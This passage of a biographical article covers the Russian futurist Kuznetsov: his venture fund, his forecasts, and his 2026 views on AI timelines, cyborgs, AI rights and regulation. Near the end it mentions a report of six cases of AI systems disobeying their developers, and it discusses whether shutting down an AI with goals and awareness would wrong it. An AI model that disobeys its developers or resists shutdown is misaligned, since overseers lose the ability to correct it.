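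Orbita itself did not close at that time. EMIS recorded a 9.54% fall in Orbita's revenue for 2024, so it was still doing business that year, and OpenSanctions lists it as active under its old name. There is no evidence that it was renamed, or that Kuznetsov registered a separate company called Digital Evolution Ventures. If the original contract still applies, the fund stopped making new investments around mid-2023 and has until around mid-2028 to sell its stakes.

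## Work as a futurist and public views on AI

Kuznetsov gradually became publicly known as a futurist. In March 2018 *Platforma* introduced Kuznetsov, who had written the essay on Russia's backwardness, as the former head of RVC and Singularity University's ambassador in Russia. In November 2020 it introduced him as the general director of Orbita. By 2023 his Startup Village biography opened with "Futurist", ahead of his firm, and in 2026 two of the three outlets that interviewed or quoted him described him only as a futurist.

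Kuznetsov's claim to be a futurist goes back to RVC, where, according to the same biography, he specialised in long-term forecasts of technology and society. The National Technology Initiative, with its road maps for future markets, was the obvious place to use them. Such forecasts faced a practical test there because officials had to decide which projects to fund. His later forecasts are for the general public, who do not have to act on them.

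### Singularity University, conferences and the press

By March 2018, Kuznetsov was the ambassador in Russia for Singularity University, a US organisation that teaches executives about fast-changing technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008. It is named after the technological singularity, the idea that AI beyond human intelligence would bring sudden, unpredictable change. Startup Village's 2025 biography of Kuznetsov still lists him as ambassador, but an undated version, probably the newest, does not.

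He may therefore have held the role for seven years or more, but its start and end dates are unknown. The 2025 entry is weak evidence that he was still active, because his biography changes little from year to year. By then the United States had sanctioned Orbita, which would have made its head an awkward representative for an American organisation. No account of what he did as ambassador has been found.

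His lectures are poorly documented too. Startup Village listed him as a speaker in 2023 and 2025 but gave no titles for his talks. His 2011 slides on technological and social challenges are the closest thing to a named, dated lecture. Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers* lists him under start-ups, and he writes there that he is most interested in conflicts where the parties differ in values rather than interests, which sounds more like mediation or public relations than forecasting. No audience figures have turned up for any of his talks, so his popularity as a speaker is unknown, despite the directory's title.

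In mid-2026 the magazine *Profil* interviewed Kuznetsov about architecture, transport and utilities in the big cities of the future, under the headline *Города будут расти вверх и уходить под землю* ("Cities Will Grow Upwards and Go Underground"). In September he discussed AI regulation on Radio Komsomolskaya Pravda, and in November he talked to *Vokrug sveta* about AI, cyborgs and the future of the state. His career gives him special knowledge of only some of these subjects.

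Kuznetsov sits on the expert council of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives. He may have joined while he was at RVC, since the agency, which opened in 2011, worked with RVC on the National Technology Initiative. His Startup Village biographies do not mention the council, and it is unclear when he joined or how much work the role involves.

Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads the department of data analysis and artificial intelligence at HSE University's computer science faculty, also commented on AI that autumn. In October, RT reported his opinion in *Аналитик Кузнецов: угрозы развития ИИ реальны* ("Analyst Kuznetsov: The Threats from AI Development Are Real"). The two men are easy to confuse because they share a surname and both think that international control of AI would be very difficult.

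### The forecasts of 2018

Kuznetsov's March 2018 essay remains his fullest public forecast. He expected Russia to admit within about two years that its resource model was dead, driven by a "deafening" awareness of how far it had fallen behind. He wrote that China and the United States were discussing space, information and medical projects on a scale that Russians could not even grasp.

The two years ended in March 2020. That month Russia refused to cut its oil production alongside OPEC, the price collapsed, and in April the government agreed to a record cut. Russia was still acting like a country that lived from oil. A leader's speech would not have been enough to prove Kuznetsov right, because President Medvedev had condemned Russia's "primitive" raw-materials economy in 2009 and the model survived.

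When Kuznetsov returned to the subject in November 2020, he put more emphasis on the state's inability to plan. He said the state was about five years behind the rest of the world, because a new trend had usually appeared by the time officials had designed and funded a programme. He also said Russia lacked a "captain's bridge", a body to set the principles of innovation policy for 20 years ahead. Without one, he said, support tools changed every two or three years, and there were by then hundreds that hardly anyone understood.

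This amounts to harsh criticism of the National Technology Initiative, although he did not present it that way. If that long-term programme had worked as planned, Russia would have had something close to the bridge he was asking for.

He still thought the state should set long-term goals, because market participants often cannot see where development is heading. His example was the merchants of Tomsk, who supposedly paid a large bribe to keep the Trans-Siberian Railway away from their city to protect their trade. The line went through what is now Novosibirsk, and Tomsk lost its importance. Kuznetsov called this a tale, and historians usually say the route was chosen because it offered a better place to bridge the Ob. Even if the story were true, it would show only that businesses can misjudge their interests, not that officials have better foresight.

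His second forecast was that the whole world would adopt programmes in the coming years to robotise its armies quickly. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons had replaced nuclear bombs and missiles as the weapons of the present technological era. This forecast has proved much more accurate than the first. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Ukraine created a separate branch of its forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. He saw the trend early, although "the whole world" was an exaggeration and people still pilot most of the drones in Ukraine.

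He was less accurate on the details. He wrote that Russia could make a prototype for the testing ground but was physically unable to build a million robots. In April 2025 Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Most of these were small, cheap and flown by a person, and many relied on Chinese parts. Kuznetsov meant autonomous machines built by a robotised domestic industry, so his claim may still hold in that narrow sense. But he seems to have overlooked how much an army could do with simple imported components.

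The political part of the forecast runs until 2028. Kuznetsov considered the elite's laziness a greater enemy than militarisation, and he hoped that fear of military defeat would rouse them. He expected this to happen when analysis of foreign armies reached the country's leaders. Instead, the army learned from its own losses in Ukraine. Putin replaced his defence minister in 2024, and investigators arrested several senior defence officials, which brought some of the turnover that Kuznetsov associated with military shocks. There is little sign of the freer, more decentralised economy that he hoped would follow.

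### How fast AI will change society

Kuznetsov wrote little about AI directly in the 2018 essay. In the closest passage, he described a factory of the future where every part of a machine has its own small computer and the parts work together as an intelligent swarm. He contrasted this with a supercomputer controlling thousands of mechanical arms, and saw the swarm as an argument for a decentralised economy. AI has so far developed rather differently. Companies train the strongest models in enormous data centres, and most people use them over the internet. Groups of cooperating AI agents are somewhat like his swarm, but they usually run on the same centralised hardware.

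By 2026 his interviews centred on AI. *Vokrug sveta* began by asking him about Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who predicted in 1993 that AI beyond human intelligence would make past experience useless. Vinge reasoned that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and that each step would take less time than the last. Kuznetsov rejects this idea, known as the singularity, which is a little surprising for a former ambassador of Singularity University, although the title does not commit anyone to a particular forecast.

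Kuznetsov answered with a theory of how societies absorb technology, in which a new technology first breaks the old arrangements and society then spends a long time building new institutions around it. He expects new industries, new owners of infrastructure and new ways for people to coordinate, as well as changes in life expectancy and in the division of labour between people and machines. He said the changes may be abrupt but will follow a logic familiar from history. He allows 10 to 15 years for this, which would mean until about 2036 to 2041.

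Kuznetsov calls himself sceptical about sudden change, but his forecast of 10 to 15 years has society reorganising faster than it did in his own historical examples. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and the internet has been changing business and politics for more than three decades. Neither example produces his figure, and he did not explain where he got it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes much faster progress in AI itself, with AI taking over most AI research during 2027 and far surpassing people by the end of that year. This does not contradict Kuznetsov's view, because he was talking about institutions and allowed that the technological break could be quick.

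The real disagreement is over whether institutions would still set the pace of change after such a break. Unlike the wheel or the internet, an AI that did research could itself invent new technologies faster than society adapted to the previous ones, and it could also help design the new institutions. Kuznetsov's analogies do not cover this possibility, which was Vinge's central point. But laws, elections and construction would still take time, and people might slow things down on purpose, so Kuznetsov's conclusion could still be right even if his analogies fail.

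The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Kuznetsov's position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects will spread over decades because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also doubt that AI will make a sudden leap to superintelligence. Kuznetsov's argument would apply to any major technology. Their case is stronger because they look at how AI itself performs, and find it less reliable in real use than its scores on standard tests suggest.

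His earlier forecasts are another reason to be cautious about the date. In 2013 he thought Russia's venture market would mature in less than ten years, and in 2018 he thought the resource model had two years left. Both times he expected institutions to change faster than they did. If he has made the same mistake again, the new order will take longer than 15 years, and very capable AI may operate under older rules for a long time.

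### Cyborgs and the status of AI

*Vokrug sveta* then asked whether genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces might change human nature. Kuznetsov said nobody yet knows how people with a direct link to a computer would behave towards others. He expected their memory, attention and access to knowledge to change, but their basic motives to stay much the same. He said people care more about creativity, justice, recognition and meaning as they satisfy their basic needs. He thought a cyborg, or an "elf" who lived for 500 years, would have the same motives but greater powers and responsibilities.

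He was more confident about society as a whole. He said history shows for certain that better communication makes society more humane. In many early cultures the word for a human being meant a member of one's own tribe, and contact between peoples gradually extended it to outsiders. The internet let people see why others think and act differently, though it did not abolish hatred. AI, he said, can go further by translating context and ways of reasoning along with the words.

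Good examples support his view, but "for certain" is too strong. In 2018 he had himself listed fake news and the manipulation of democracy on social networks among the problems no country knew how to solve. He had also praised the Reformation for its fierce debates. Printing helped spread those debates, and more than a century of religious wars followed. Better communication helps people understand strangers but also organise against them, and AI translation would probably do both.

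The magazine's headline for the interview plays on the Russian words for "slave-owners" and "robot-owners", which differ by one letter. Kuznetsov said that while AI is a tool, the issue is safety and control, not its rights. This would change if AI acquired memory, its own goals, an awareness of its position and the ability to make decisions. Society would then have to redraw the line between a tool, a subject and a new kind of intelligent being. By the twenty-second century, he said, wanting to keep such a system as a thing forever might look as archaic as ancient slavery. He did not think this would require a revolt by AI, since people might come to understand what had changed.

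AI already loosely meets some of these conditions. Many agents keep notes between sessions and make a long series of decisions while they work. Awareness and having its own goals are harder conditions for AI to meet. An agent usually gets its task from a person and its habits from training, and a model that describes its situation accurately may only be repeating patterns in its data. Kuznetsov did not suggest how to tell this from awareness, or say when he expects AI to meet all the conditions.

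His list also leaves out the ability to feel. Many philosophers believe that a being's interests matter morally because it can suffer or enjoy its life. A company has records, aims and ways of making decisions, and the law treats it as a person for some purposes, but nobody thinks that closing it hurts the company itself. Shutting down an AI with all the abilities on his list might be no different. The comparison with slavery has the same weakness, because slaves were plainly human beings who could suffer, and people would still need to find out whether an AI can.

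### Regulation and the misuse of AI

In September 2026 Kuznetsov responded on Radio Komsomolskaya Pravda to Bill Gates's proposal for an international organisation to control AI. The news site Life.ru quoted and paraphrased his remarks in *Страшны люди, а не ИИ* ("People Are Frightening, Not AI"). He thought the proposal was unlikely to work if it copied existing forms of regulation. He said a trained model can run almost anywhere with enough computing power, so old rules would be very easy to evade and the world would have to invent completely new ones. He did not describe these new rules in the remarks that Life.ru reported.

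Kuznetsov attributed the danger of AI to people who use it for bad purposes. The article mentions cybercrime and the development of dangerous biological and chemical substances. It also warns that strict limits modelled on those on nuclear technology could hold back useful work, but it does not clearly attribute that warning to him.

Misuse is a serious danger, but an AI system can also cause harm that nobody intends by doing something its developers did not want. The Life.ru page linked to another of the site's stories, which reported that OpenAI had disclosed six unexpected cases of AI disobedience in half a year. Kuznetsov's view fits his idea that AI is still a tool, but people also regulate tools that can fail dangerously without being misused, such as aircraft and medicines.

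He also warned that large technology companies could lobby the bodies responsible for AI safety and use them to restrict small developers. This follows from his experience in Russia, where he had accused large companies of raising barriers against newcomers. The risk is real, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small one. He also has an interest in the matter, since the fund he managed invested in small technology companies, including one that makes medical AI. Regulators could reduce the risk by applying the strictest rules only to models that take a very large amount of computing power to train, which would exempt most small firms.

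Control of computing power is also the most obvious answer to his first objection. Anyone who has a trained model can copy the file at almost no cost, but the chips that train and run it are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments can track chip sales, inspect large data centres and require a licence before a company trains a very powerful model. This is consistent with Kuznetsov's own statement that a model can run anywhere *with enough computing power*.

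Such controls would work best before a model is trained and against anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies at once. They would do much less about a model that its developer has already published, particularly one small enough to run on ordinary computers. More efficient methods also reduce the number of chips needed for the same result. The misuse Kuznetsov fears may need very little hardware, since one person with a single copy could look for a way to make a dangerous substance. His objection largely stands for that danger, and the better defences may be testing models before release and controlling the laboratory materials such a person would need.
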